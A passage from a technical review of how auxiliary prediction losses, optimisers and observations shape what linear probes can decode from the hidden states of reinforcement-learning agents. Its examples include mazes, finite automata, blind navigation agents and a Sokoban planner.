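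The hidden state also represented the agent's uncertainty about its position. In a simple grid world, the agent saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it. At first, the probe spread its prediction over many squares and ruled out only those that the agent's past moves made impossible. When the agent saw a wall at step 32, the prediction narrowed to three neighbouring squares, and about 20 steps later it settled on one. The initial spread is weak evidence that the hidden state represented uncertainty, because a probe also gives a spread-out prediction when the hidden state lacks information. The better evidence is that the prediction narrowed as the agent's history allowed and stayed narrow afterwards.

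In the maze, where the objects' positions changed every episode, all the methods gave almost the same loss when decoding those positions, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the representations held no information about where the objects were. They suspected that the objects made too little difference to what the agent would see. To test this, they built two small rooms with two objects each. The objects did nothing in one room, while touching an object in the other sent the agent back to its starting point, which changed its view completely.

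The probe's loss on the objects' positions was lower in the second room for every method. With action-conditional CPC it was 0.164 in the first room and 0.086 in the second, and with next-frame prediction it was 0.148 and 0.108. In the second room the probe could still locate an object after the agent had moved elsewhere, whereas in the first it lost track of the object as soon as the agent turned away. Being sent back also changed where the agent spent its time, which may have affected the losses, but their explanation does predict the difference in memory.

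The contrastive loss tends not to train a memory for objects. Suppose the classifier can usually recognise the real future frame from the agent's position and direction, and outputs 0.98 for real frames and 0.02 for false ones. Its loss is then only 0.04. Remembering every object in the room could lower the loss by at most that much, so very little gradient is left to train such a memory. SimCore has to encode objects to predict frames well, because if an object fills 5% of the frame, a network that encodes the agent's exact position but not the object will predict those pixels badly.

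Gregor and colleagues offered much the same explanation for results from Random City, a plane covered with coloured boxes whose layout changed every episode. A hand-written policy collected the data, so reward again had no influence. Probes decoded the agent's position and a top-down map of the city from the hidden state. The contrastive loss gave the most accurate positions at every overshoot length, while generative prediction gave the best maps. Up to a point, longer overshoots improved both positions and maps for all the losses, with the largest gains in the generative model's maps.

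Gregor and colleagues illustrate the range with two sets of decoded maps. The contrastive model with an overshoot of 1 had a squared error of about 160, while a generative model with an overshoot of 12 had an error of about 117. The generative model also had an extra memory module, so the loss alone doesn't account for the difference.

Another of Gregor and colleagues' models stored a vector for every past step in memory. This should have kept almost everything, yet the maps decoded from it were worse than those from a memory that compressed its contents. The information was probably there, but in a form that was hard to decode with the probe. Gregor and colleagues note that this raises the question of what should count as a good summary of the past, since a complete recording would contain everything.

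Object identity is therefore an especially hard test for CPC. Das and colleagues reconstructed a top-down view of the furnished room better using the CPC agent's hidden state than using the reward-only agent's. CPC added some knowledge of the layout, but not of the shapes and colours that the questions were about. Predicting pixels isn't enough by itself either, since next-frame prediction also failed to capture the objects in Guo and colleagues' maze. SimCore combines detailed prediction with a long overshoot, but Das and colleagues didn't test a one-step version, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

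Adding reward to training can make maps harder to decode. When Gregor and colleagues trained SimCore together with a policy in DeepMind Lab, the agent learned faster than one without SimCore, but the map probe's error varied widely during training. They suggest that the reward gradients or the policy's changing behaviour may have disturbed the hidden state, or that the network kept changing how it stored the map. Longer overshoots gave better maps but no more reward, perhaps because the agent could find its way by landmarks on the horizon without a map.

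### Depth prediction and position in mazes

Auxiliary losses about the present can also affect what a probe finds. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained A3C agents in 3D mazes with two such losses. One trained the agent to estimate a coarse 4 × 16 map of depth, the distance to whatever lay ahead, from the colour image. The other trained it to detect loop closure, meaning whether it had returned to a place visited earlier in the episode.

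A linear probe then predicted the agent's position from its last hidden layer, choosing among 50 to 135 locations. The table gives its accuracy for the best agent of each type:

| Maze | Reward-only, no memory | Reward-only, LSTM | Depth prediction from the LSTM | Depth prediction and loop closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 64.3% | 88.6% | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| Large, fixed goal | 55.6% | 80.4% | 94.0% | 92.6% |
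| Small, changing goal | 51.8% | 51.1% | 85.5% | 83.7% |
| Large, changing goal | 30.0% | 33.4% | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| I-shaped | 42.2% | 87.8% | 62.3% | 61.0% |

Position could be decoded accurately from the reward-only LSTM agent in the mazes with fixed goals. With changing goals, decoding was hardly more accurate than from a network without memory, and the auxiliary losses improved it greatly. The reward-only agent lagged partly because it learned more slowly. When Mirowski and colleagues doubled the training in the large maze with changing goals, its decoding accuracy rose from 33% to about 65%, still below the 72% that the agent with depth prediction had reached with half as much training.

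This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the auxiliary losses, because the agents trained with them also had a second LSTM layer and received their own speed, last action and last reward as inputs. Speed helps an agent track its position. Mirowski and colleagues trained an agent with these additions but no auxiliary losses, but they reported only how quickly it earned reward. In the mazes with changing goals, it learned no faster than the plain LSTM agent, while adding depth prediction made learning much faster. The depth loss is therefore the more likely cause of the better position decoding, though the extra inputs could have improved the probe's accuracy without affecting reward.

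In the I-shaped maze, the agents with auxiliary losses earned more reward, but their positions were harder to decode. The maze is nearly symmetrical, and reaching one arm takes the same sequence of turns as reaching the diagonally opposite arm. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that an efficient policy doesn't need to represent which of the two arms the agent is in. When they plotted the activations of the top LSTM layer, the four goal positions formed four clusters in the reward-only agent but only two in an agent with auxiliary losses. The lower LSTM layer, which the probe didn't read, may have kept the missing information.

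### The layout of a gridworld

Differences in behaviour complicate both the furnished-room and the maze results. Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, avoided them by training every version of their agent on data from random actions. The agent learned to reach a hidden reward on an 8 × 8 grid, and its encoder compressed each observation into a vector z of ten numbers. They compared three versions:

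- a reward-only Q-learning agent;
- an agent with an added loss that pushes the vectors of randomly chosen states apart;
- an agent with that loss and a predictive one.

The predictive loss trains a network T to predict how the vector will change after each action:

L = ‖z_t + T(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

Each observation showed the agent's own square, so all the versions had enough information to identify the state, but they arranged it differently. Fang and Stachenfeld plotted the 64 vectors in three dimensions. With prediction, neighbouring squares tended to lie close together and the plot resembled the grid. The reward-only agent spread out the states near the reward. The agent that only pushed states apart spaced them evenly, regardless of which squares were connected.

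These plots are less precise than a probe score. Fang and Stachenfeld also chose the loss weights based on final reward, and the weight for pushing states apart was ten times larger without prediction than with it. This difference could account for some of the even spacing.

A transfer test gives firmer evidence that the features encoded the dynamics. After training, Fang and Stachenfeld froze the encoder and retrained only the value network on a changed task. When they moved the reward, agents whose predictive loss covered a longer horizon learned the new task faster. When they scrambled the connections between squares, the predictive agents did worse than the agent that only pushed states apart, as one would expect if their features reflected the old connections. This disadvantage grew as more of the training data came from the agent's own policy rather than from random actions.

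The effect of the predictive loss on reward depended on how predictable the environment was. Fang and Stachenfeld made each action fail with probability p, in which case the agent moved in one of the other three directions. The benefit of the predictive loss disappeared as p rose to 0.5. At p = 0.5, the agent moves in the intended direction half the time and in each of the other directions 1/6 of the time. The two sideways directions cancel out on average, so the average move is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 of a step in the intended direction. A squared error trains the network to predict this average, which is a poor guide to where the agent will be. A generative loss like SimCore's might work better, but the experiment didn't test one. The experiment also measured only reward, so the features may still have captured some of the layout.

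### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the furnished-room experiment with much larger agents. Recent papers compare the hidden states of agents trained with and without auxiliary losses, but their tasks are small or their losses directly train the agent on the information that the probe decodes.

The most careful of these experiments are in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025). The tasks are simple enough to calculate the ideal belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has seen. With two slot machines whose odds never change, for example, this depends only on how often each machine has won and lost, so a win and then a loss on one machine should leave the agent in the same belief state as a loss and then a win.

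An ordinary probe can show that a hidden state contains the ideal belief, but not that it leaves out irrelevant details such as the order of wins. Kuo and colleagues therefore trained one network to map the agent's states to the ideal beliefs and another to map the beliefs back to the agent's states. Both mappings can be accurate only if the states and beliefs contain the same information. They also checked whether the mapped states led to equally good decisions.

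Agents whose encoder learned by predicting observations and rewards came closer to the ideal beliefs than reward-only agents, even when both had learned optimal policies. This gap also affected how much reward the agents earned in tasks that required them to seek out information. In one such task, only one of ten slot machines is good, paying 5, and an eleventh machine pays little but its payout reveals which one is good. Kuo and colleagues blocked the policy's gradients from reaching the predictive encoder, so the experiment compares learning from prediction with learning from reward and doesn't test the effect of adding a predictive loss to reward training.

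Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used a much larger world, a 96 × 96 arena. The agent had to find food and water and avoid predators while seeing only the 9 × 11 squares around it. In some versions, an auxiliary loss trained the network to output the agent's position relative to its starting point. Without this loss, a linear probe could not decode the agent's position better than chance.

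The reward-only result is more informative, because the loss used the true position as its target. Agents trained only on reward did as well as those trained with the loss in small arenas and fell behind only in large ones, so they could often find food without an easily decodable record of where they were. Position had been much easier to decode from Mirowski and colleagues' reward-only agents in mazes with fixed goals, but those mazes kept the same layout, and the agents could learn to recognise places by sight, whereas each arena here was new.

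*SkyNet* (2026) compares a planning agent for a game with hidden cards with and without auxiliary heads that encourage it to track hidden information. The researchers scored linear probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. Only one version of the hidden state gave positive scores for both players' hidden cards, and these were low, at 0.076 for the agent's own cards and 0.168 for the opponent's. The plain agent's scores were negative. The auxiliary heads helped, but the probes still could not recover most of the hidden information.

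An auxiliary loss can also be redundant. In the simplest of Allchin's tasks, even training the network to output the true hidden state added almost nothing, because the network had already learned that state from the reward.

Studies of more complex tasks still rely mainly on task scores. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents to predict each other's movements and rewards. In a football simulation, the teams scored in 84% of attempts with these losses and 8% without them. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to richer hidden states and show that better predictions accompany better play. But they didn't probe the agents trained without the losses, so the gain could also have come from more stable training.

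*EnvRL* (2026) applies similar losses to language-model agents, training them to predict the text that describes the next state of their environment and to infer which action caused a given change. These models already encode a great deal about the world from training on text, so a decoding experiment on them would also need to test the same model before any reinforcement learning, as a control.

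## Tests with a known hidden state that vary reward, optimiser and observations

The furnished-room experiment didn't test whether agents learn hidden facts that affect their reward, because the reward there didn't depend on what the objects were. Allchin tested this with small machines whose state determines the reward. The agent never sees that state, but the experimenter knows it at every step.

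### Steering a machine the agent can't see

In the parity task, the machine reads a string of 0s and 1s and has two states, which record whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, there is a 0.5 probability that the agent chooses the next symbol; otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step and how many steps remain. Its only reward comes at the end, and is 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state (here, even) and 0 otherwise. After 1, 0, 1, 1 the count is odd, so if the agent controls the last step, it should play 1 to make the count even.

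The symbols fully determine the machine's state, so the agent has no real uncertainty to resolve, but it does have to compute the state and remember it. Because the state never appears in the input, a network can track it through a new random string only if its weights apply the machine's transition rule or something equivalent. A good probe score on parity is therefore some evidence that the network has learned the machine's dynamics as well as its current state. In a game that shows the ball on the screen, a good probe score on the ball's position wouldn't be evidence about dynamics.

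Allchin scores each agent against the best possible play. If V(q, r) is the best chance of success from machine state q with r steps left, c is the probability that the agent controls a step, and δ(q, a) is the state that symbol a leads to, then

V(q, 0) = 1 if q is accepting, otherwise 0

V(q, r) = c · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

On parity, the agent controls the last step with probability 0.5. When it does, it can always succeed, and otherwise it succeeds with probability 0.5, so the best success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Normalised reward is the agent's success rate divided by this maximum. Random play succeeds half the time, so its normalised reward is 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67.

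A linear probe then predicts the machine's state from the features that the policy uses. Its score is the probe gap, which is its accuracy minus that of always guessing the most common state. The last measurement, a capacity check, trains the same kind of network directly on labels of the machine's state. A GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, reached an accuracy of 1.00, even on strings four times as long as those it had trained on. (A transformer reached only 0.54 on long parity strings.) When a GRU agent's probe fails, then, the network could have represented the state but didn't learn to. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a proof that even a linear recurrent memory can exactly track the state of a hidden process whose transitions are deterministic.

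### The optimiser and the training budget

Allchin trained GRU agents with A2C and with PPO. The A2C here was deliberately basic. PPO trains several times on each batch of episodes, limits how far the policy can move per update and uses the value head to smooth its estimates of how good each action was. Each algorithm ran with two ways of crediting actions, either giving every step the full final reward or discounting it for earlier steps. The other task in this comparison was a counter of 3, a machine that reads the string as a binary number and accepts if the number is divisible by 3. Each figure is the mean of five runs:

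| Training | Parity, reward | Parity, probe gap | Counter of 3, reward | Counter of 3, probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

On parity, A2C played no better than chance, and its probe found no sign of the hidden state. PPO did only slightly better on both measures. Its normalised reward of 0.80 means that it chose correctly about 70% of the time when it controlled the last step. Results varied a lot between runs.

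Allchin wrote down the competing explanations and a decision rule before running PPO, and concludes that the optimiser matters more than the credit scheme. This is right for the two schemes tested. But PPO's smoothed estimates also assign credit, and the comparison changed them along with everything else, so we can't tell from it which part of PPO helped.

With five times as much training, A2C's normalised reward on the counter of 3 rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and its probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34, so its earlier failure on that task was due to too little training. On parity, neither measure changed. A null result from probing a reward-only agent may therefore reflect how the agent was trained more than what reward can teach.

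Adding a reward at every step, based on the values from best play, also raised the probe gap, to 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on the counter of 3. Agents with an auxiliary loss that trained them to output the machine's true state reached 0.28 and 0.36. Agents can evidently learn the state about as well from frequent reward as from labels, although this reward was itself computed from the true state.

### Larger counters

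With its usual reward, PPO did worse as the counters grew. On the counter of 3 it recovered 0.99 of the probe gap that agents trained on the true state reached, but only 0.31 on a counter of 11. Supervised GRUs learned every counter perfectly, so capacity doesn't explain the decline. The true-state loss had almost no effect on reward on the smallest counters and improved it most on the hardest ones.

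The 0.99 compares one trained agent with another, so it doesn't mean that the probe decoded the state perfectly. On random play, a perfect probe would have a gap of about 0.60 on the counter of 3, compared with 0.36 for the agents trained on the true state. Part of that difference may come from behaviour, because an agent that often steers towards one state makes that state more common, which raises the baseline.

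### Separating the prediction loss from the observations

Agents outside the laboratory can't train on the true state, so Allchin also tried two losses that need no labels. One trained the network to predict the current symbol from the features used to choose the action. On parity and the counter of 3, it didn't increase the probe gap and sometimes lowered reward. This is unsurprising because half the symbols are unpredictable random draws, and the rest are the agent's own choices, which depend on the machine's state only if the policy already does.

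The other loss trained the network to predict the extra input symbol described earlier, which identifies the machine's state with probability β and is otherwise noise. The results for a counter of 5 were:

| Extra symbol | Prediction loss | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Always noise (β = 0) | yes | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Informative 10% of the time (β = 0.1) | no | 0.90 | 0.38 |
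| Informative 10% of the time (β = 0.1) | yes | 0.93 | 0.47 |

From the second row to the last, the gap rises by 0.33. The third row splits this into 0.24 from the informative symbols and 0.09 from the loss for predicting them. The 0.09 estimate is more reliable, because the last two rows come from five matched runs each and vary little. The first two rows come from three runs each and vary widely. A separate set of five runs without the extra symbol had an average gap of 0.24, and against that baseline the informative symbols contribute only 0.14. This is still more than the loss contributes, but the margin is uncertain.

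The observations' share reflects more than copying the input. With five equally common states and five symbols, the latest symbol matches the state with probability 0.1 + 0.9/5 = 0.28, so a probe that relied on it alone would have a gap of 0.08. To reach 0.38, the network must combine information over many steps. The ordinary symbols already determine the state, so the extra ones aren't strictly necessary, but they gave reward training a starting point.

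The loss helps even though its targets are mostly noise. A network with no information about the state has an average loss of log 5 = 1.61, and one with exact information can reduce this only to 1.59. But this small incentive applies at every step, while the reward arrives once per episode. With the loss, the probe gap matched that of agents trained on the true state. The loss improved reward more on strings of 65 to 128 symbols, much longer than any in training, where normalised reward rose from 0.61 to 0.80.

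With β = 0, the same loss provided no useful training signal, so its effect depends on the observations. A version in which the agent must predict the extra symbol but never receives it as input would further separate the effect of the loss from that of the observations.

### Why early actions get little credit

Allchin predicts trouble with parity and the counter of 3 before any training, because both are permutation automata, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same state. On the counter of 3, for example, appending a 0 doubles the binary number, so the remainders 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 2 and 1, which are still distinct. Two different states therefore stay different however many symbols follow. By contrast, the state of a machine that accepts strings ending in 101 depends only on the last few symbols, so a short memory is enough.

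When the hidden state depends on every earlier symbol, it is hard to learn from a reward at the end. On parity, a single random symbol after the agent's action makes even and odd equally likely whatever the action was, so the final reward carries no information about it. On a counter modulo 5, the action's effect fades more gradually. If three random symbols follow the action, there are eight equally likely endings, and either one or two of them make the number divisible by 5. The agent's choice can therefore raise the chance of success from 0.125 to 0.25 at most. Each further random symbol halves this difference.

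Allchin turns this into a bound on how much an action can contribute to the policy's gradient. With s steps still to come, the bound is proportional to

(c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ

where σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. With c = 0.5, the factor per step is 0.5 for parity, where σ = 0, and about 0.90 for the counter of 5, where σ = 0.81. Over 20 steps, the factors multiply to about one millionth and 0.13.

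The bound assumes that the agent's later choices don't depend on what happens after the action, which is roughly true of an untrained policy. A trained policy can escape the bound. On parity, for example, an agent can remember a random symbol and play the same one later to cancel its effect. The last action also keeps its full credit. The argument therefore explains why learning starts slowly but doesn't show that learning is impossible. It is consistent with A2C's failure to escape the bound on parity. It doesn't explain why larger counters are harder, because an action's influence halves with each random symbol regardless of the counter's size.

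A machine with an irreversible success or failure doesn't have this problem, since an early mistake still matters at the end. Letting the agent preserve a good state also helps. When Allchin gave the counter of 5 a "hold" symbol that leaves the state unchanged, normalised reward rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and the probe gap from 0.17 to 0.27.

### Agents with reward but no state, and state but no reward

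To test the warning sign on new machines, Allchin generated 153 at random, with three to seven states each, and trained PPO agents on all of them. A machine counted as a failure if the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over the majority baseline. By this standard, 86 of the 103 permutation automata failed, compared with 20 of the other 50. Being a permutation automaton is therefore a useful warning of failure, but machines without this property can still fail.

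These results changed little under different measurements. With a nonlinear probe, 103 of the 106 failures remained, and probing the agents on random play raised the count for permutation automata from 86 to 93. But the percentages don't estimate how common such failures are in general, because the sample deliberately included many machines of a rare type. None of the seven machines that Allchin extracted from real business and hospital records had the permutation property, and agents learned all seven.

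In most of the failures, the agents earned low reward, so they had learned neither the task nor the state. High reward without a decodable state was rare. The clearest case was a machine that checks the digits of product barcodes, where the probe stayed at chance, scoring 0.03, even though a supervised network could learn the state perfectly. Agents on the task of ending a string in 101 earned almost the same reward, but the probe scored 0.65 on them.

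The opposite failure, in which agents held the information and still acted badly, was more common. Of the 47 random machines whose state the probe could read, 21 had agents with a normalised reward below 0.85. Allchin saw an extreme version when training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to steer a counter of 7 over eight steps. In five of six runs the model came close to the best possible reward, but in four of those its performance then fell below random play. After one collapse, a probe still read the counter's state with 78% accuracy, against a chance level of at most 20%. However, the state could be read with 87% accuracy before any reinforcement learning, so the information did not come from training on reward.

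Agents can also use the state, as interventions on their activations show. Allchin edited the GRU's activations along the direction that the probe associates with a different machine state and checked whether the agent switched to the action that suits that state. Across seven policies, the agent switched in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for edits of the same size in random directions. All seven policies had learned the state with the help of an auxiliary loss. The result therefore shows that a policy can come to rely on information that such a loss supplies, but not whether agents trained on reward alone use what they encode.

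### Related tests from 2026

All of these results come from a single author and seem not to have been independently replicated yet. The designed machines have at most 11 states, the largest extracted one has 20, and most comparisons use three to five runs. Three other papers from 2026 test some of the same ideas in different settings.

Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents in 60 small grid worlds with hidden rules and a single reward at the end. Their auxiliary loss trained the network to output a short description of the agent's position, goal, current subgoal, recent progress and inventory, using labels mostly from the simulator. On the easiest tasks, agents did well with or without the loss. It helped on every task where the agent first had to create the goal object but could do so just by walking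 and picking things up. On tasks where the agent also had to put one object beside another at the end, the loss helped considerably in almost half. On the hardest tasks, which required lining objects up to create a new one, agents failed with or without the loss.

This resembles the pattern with counters, where training on the true state helped most when training on reward alone worked poorly. The labels also gave the network the goal, which the agent otherwise had to discover, so the gain might have come from that. But on one task, predicting only the goal and subgoal helped very little, while predicting only position and progress worked well.

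Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, probed recurrent agents for a different known quantity, the value gradient, which measures how the best achievable outcome changes with each part of the physical state. They computed this gradient numerically for a stabilisation task. When agents were trained on reward alone, most hidden states contained no more information about the gradient than a linear function of the physical state could provide. Adding an auxiliary loss that matched the hidden state to the gradient of the agent's own value estimate raised nearly all of them above that level. The value estimate comes from reward, so the agent already had the information. As with the stepwise reward on parity, a more direct training signal put it into the layers that choose actions.

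Some tasks may not require the recurrent layers to learn. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze these layers at their random initial weights and trained only the layers around them. Over 18 memory tasks, agents with a frozen linear recurrent network had an average return of 0.464, compared with 0.458 when that network was trained. Agents with frozen GRUs achieved 89% of the return of those with trained GRUs. In a test of pure recall, the frozen linear network retained a one-bit cue over 256 steps without error.

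Wang and colleagues measured only scores, but their results suggest that a probe could recover much past information from a recurrent layer never trained on reward. This seems not to extend to counting. They cite an earlier study in which A2C agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting tasks. A probe of a GRU trained with A2C on parity also performed at chance. A random network can preserve a cue but is unlikely to update a count correctly after every symbol, so decoding a count is better evidence of learning than decoding a remembered cue.

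## What can be decoded from agents trained on reward alone

Researchers have also decoded maps, beliefs and plans from agents in much bigger environments than Allchin's machines, and they often attribute these representations to reinforcement learning. That attribution is justified only if no other loss was used to train the network, and some well-known agents were trained with another loss as well.

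### Auxiliary losses behind well-known results

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game set in 3D mazes and landscapes, from screen pixels. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag, and asked each about five moments between 20 frames in the past and 20 frames in the future. They then used linear probes to test whether the answers to these 200 questions could be decoded from the agent's recurrent state.

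The probe scored 91% at detecting whether both flags were lying away from their bases, compared with 70% when applied to a simpler agent that had trained against copies of itself. (The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" moment above a random "no" moment, so guessing gives 50%.) One neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that these concepts had emerged "purely through RL-based training".

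The result is still interesting because nobody trained the agents on the answers, but the experiment can't show what reward alone would have taught them. The supplementary material lists two of UNREAL's auxiliary tasks, pixel control and reward prediction, among the losses for every agent, including the one that scored 70%. Only pixel control adds a signal other than reward, and none of the ablations removed it. The main agent also had a slow recurrent network, which updated every few steps, and a fast one, which updated at every step. A further loss, which resembles self-prediction, kept the fast network's summary of the situation close to what the slow network had predicted. The screen also displayed the player's flag status, which may have made a few of the questions easy.

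Auxiliary losses can greatly improve an agent's win rate in this game. In *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later agent won 62% of its matches against scripted opponents without its auxiliary losses and nearly 90% with them. These win rates don't show whether the losses made more facts decodable.

Other well-known results have similar complications. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, point out that the networks found to contain units resembling grid cells, neurons that help mammals navigate, were trained directly to work out their position from their own movements. Researchers have also decoded chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero. It has no auxiliary loss of the usual kind, but Bush and colleagues list it among agents that search with a known model of their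 environment. AlphaZero's network learns to copy the moves this search selects, so the rules of chess influence its training directly.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans and colleagues trained agents without auxiliary losses to reach a given point in 3D copies of real buildings, using PPO for about two billion steps. The agents had no camera. At each step they received the goal's position, their own position and heading relative to the start, their last action and, once they were within half a metre of the goal, their distance from it. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop.

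The agents reached the goal 95% of the time in buildings they had never visited. Their paths scored 63% for efficiency, where a failure counts as 0 and the shortest possible path as 100%. Agents without memory almost never succeeded.

Wijmans and colleagues found that a linear probe on the recurrent state detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and a probe on just ten of the 3,072 activations reached 96%. The agents had no collision sensor, but a collision makes a forward move change the agent's position less than usual, so the network only has to compare two successive position readings. The researchers compared the probe with random guessing (50%) rather than with an untrained network.

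The evidence for maps has better controls. A decoder with several layers used the agent's final memory to draw a floor plan of the walkable space within 2.5 metres of its path. The score was the area shared by the true and predicted floor space, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. For example, two 10-square-metre areas that share 5 square metres would score 5/15, or 33%. The trained agent's memory gave an average score of 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path.

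Wijmans and colleagues also gave the first agent's final memory to a second agent, which then made the same trip. The second agent's efficiency was 85%, 22 points above the first agent's. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, were 13 points less efficient than the agent given the real memory, so 13 points is the fairer estimate of what the memory contributed. The memory was equally useful for the trip back from the goal to the start. The second agent also took shortcuts through places the first had never visited.

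### What the shaped reward and the position sensor supply

These agents had more help than a reward on arrival. Their reward for each step before stopping was

r = d(s) − d(s′) − 0.001

where d is the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal. Suppose the goal is just behind a wall and the only door is to the left. A step to the left brings the agent no closer in a straight line, but it shortens the walk by 0.25 metres and earns 0.249. A step to the right lengthens the walk and costs 0.251. During training, the reward therefore carries information about the floor plan at nearly every step.

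The agents can't have built their maps in the tests from the shaped reward, because the buildings were new and the agents received no reward there. But the shaped reward could have taught them during training how to explore, what to remember and what buildings are usually like. An agent rewarded only on arrival might have learned the same things much more slowly, or not at all, as with Allchin's parity task.

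The position sensor probably contributes more to the maps themselves. It has no noise, so the agent never has to estimate where it is. Anywhere the agent has been must be walkable, so its past positions already form a partial floor plan. The network has to store what is useful from these positions and infer what lies beside the path.

The untrained network received the same positions, so training must account for the 20-point gain in the floor plans. A decoder trained on the raw list of positions would be a stricter control, because it would show whether the agent's memory contains anything that the list doesn't. Some of the knowledge is also in the decoder. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder tended to draw a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, and it could have learned this from the buildings in its own training data.

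Li and colleagues mention these maps as close in spirit to their definition of a world model. Whether the maps count as "learned" under that definition depends on whether the input is the latest observation or all the past positions. A fairly simple function of the past positions could produce part of a floor plan, but no simple function of the latest observation could produce one.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

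In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) asked whether reward-trained networks track the belief state, which is the probability of each possible state. They trained five types of recurrent network with Q-learning and no other loss, giving them only the latest observation and the previous action at each step.

In one task, the agent walks down a corridor of length 50 to a crossroads, where a treasure lies either up or down. The first observation shows which, and the agent has to remember it. The agent gets a reward of 4 for reaching the treasure and −0.1 for bumping into a wall.

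Lambrechts and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief. An optimal agent visits 102 states equally often, so the mutual information can be at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The treasure's location accounts for only one of these bits, and the agent's position for the other 5.67. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits.

To choose the right turn, the agent needs only that one bit and the ability to recognise the crossroads. Its network must also represent how far the agent has walked if it is to estimate values accurately. With a discount of 0.98, a treasure that the agent will reach on its 51st move is worth 4 × 0.98⁵⁰ = 1.46, and one that it will reach on its 26th move is worth 2.41. Lambrechts and colleagues likewise note that the value function generally requires more information about the past than the optimal policy does.

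Networks with more information about the belief also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.82 in this maze. Behaviour could explain part of this, because an agent that gets stuck near the start visits fewer states and has less to keep track of. Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the measurement on data collected with partly and fully random actions. The information still increased during training, so better exploration isn't the whole explanation.

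Mutual information has a different weakness from a linear probe's accuracy. It is the same for any reversible encoding of the information, so a high value shows that the belief is recoverable in principle but not that a simple probe could read it.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied also had no predictive loss. It learned from rewards of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for completing the level and −0.01 for every step. Besides the policy and value losses, training included only terms that kept the policy varied and kept some of the network's outputs and weights small. After 250 million steps, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

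The agent's input is an 8 × 8 board that shows what is on each square. Three recurrent layers each store 32 numbers for every square and update them three times before each move, in steps that Bush and colleagues call ticks. For each square, the probes predict the direction from which the agent will next approach and the direction in which a box will next be pushed.

The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could have high accuracy without finding any plan. The table therefore gives F1 scores for the four directions only. The probes read the third layer or the raw board, at either the square itself or the 3 × 3 block around it:

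| Concept | Probe's view | Agent's activations | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's approach | one square | 0.80–0.84 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent's approach | 3 × 3 squares | 0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Box push | one square | 0.81–0.88 | 0–0.31 |
| Box push | 3 × 3 squares | 0.92–0.93 | 0.40–0.42 |

The one-square comparison exaggerates what the agent learned, because one square's contents reveal almost nothing about the agent's route. The 3 × 3 comparison is fairer, and the gap is still large. Probes that predicted the agent's action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than probes of the raw board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a set of routes on the board instead of a list of moves.

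The agent's plan improves while it waits. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. In the paper's examples, several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaces a route that is blocked.

The extra ticks also help the agent solve levels. The agent was tested on 200 levels designed so that the obvious first push blocks a corridor it needs later. It solved none of them when it started moving immediately, but most of them after a pause. With the probes' vectors added to its activations, it solved some of them without the pause. The same kind of edit steered the agent onto longer routes in the earlier experiments, but here it improved the agent's play.

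These probes decode only what the agent is going to do, which is much less than the environment's full dynamics. The replaced routes suggest that the network computes some consequences of actions it doesn't take. But Bush and colleagues didn't decode those consequences directly, and their account of how the agent searches is based mainly on examples.

### Rules in a value estimate

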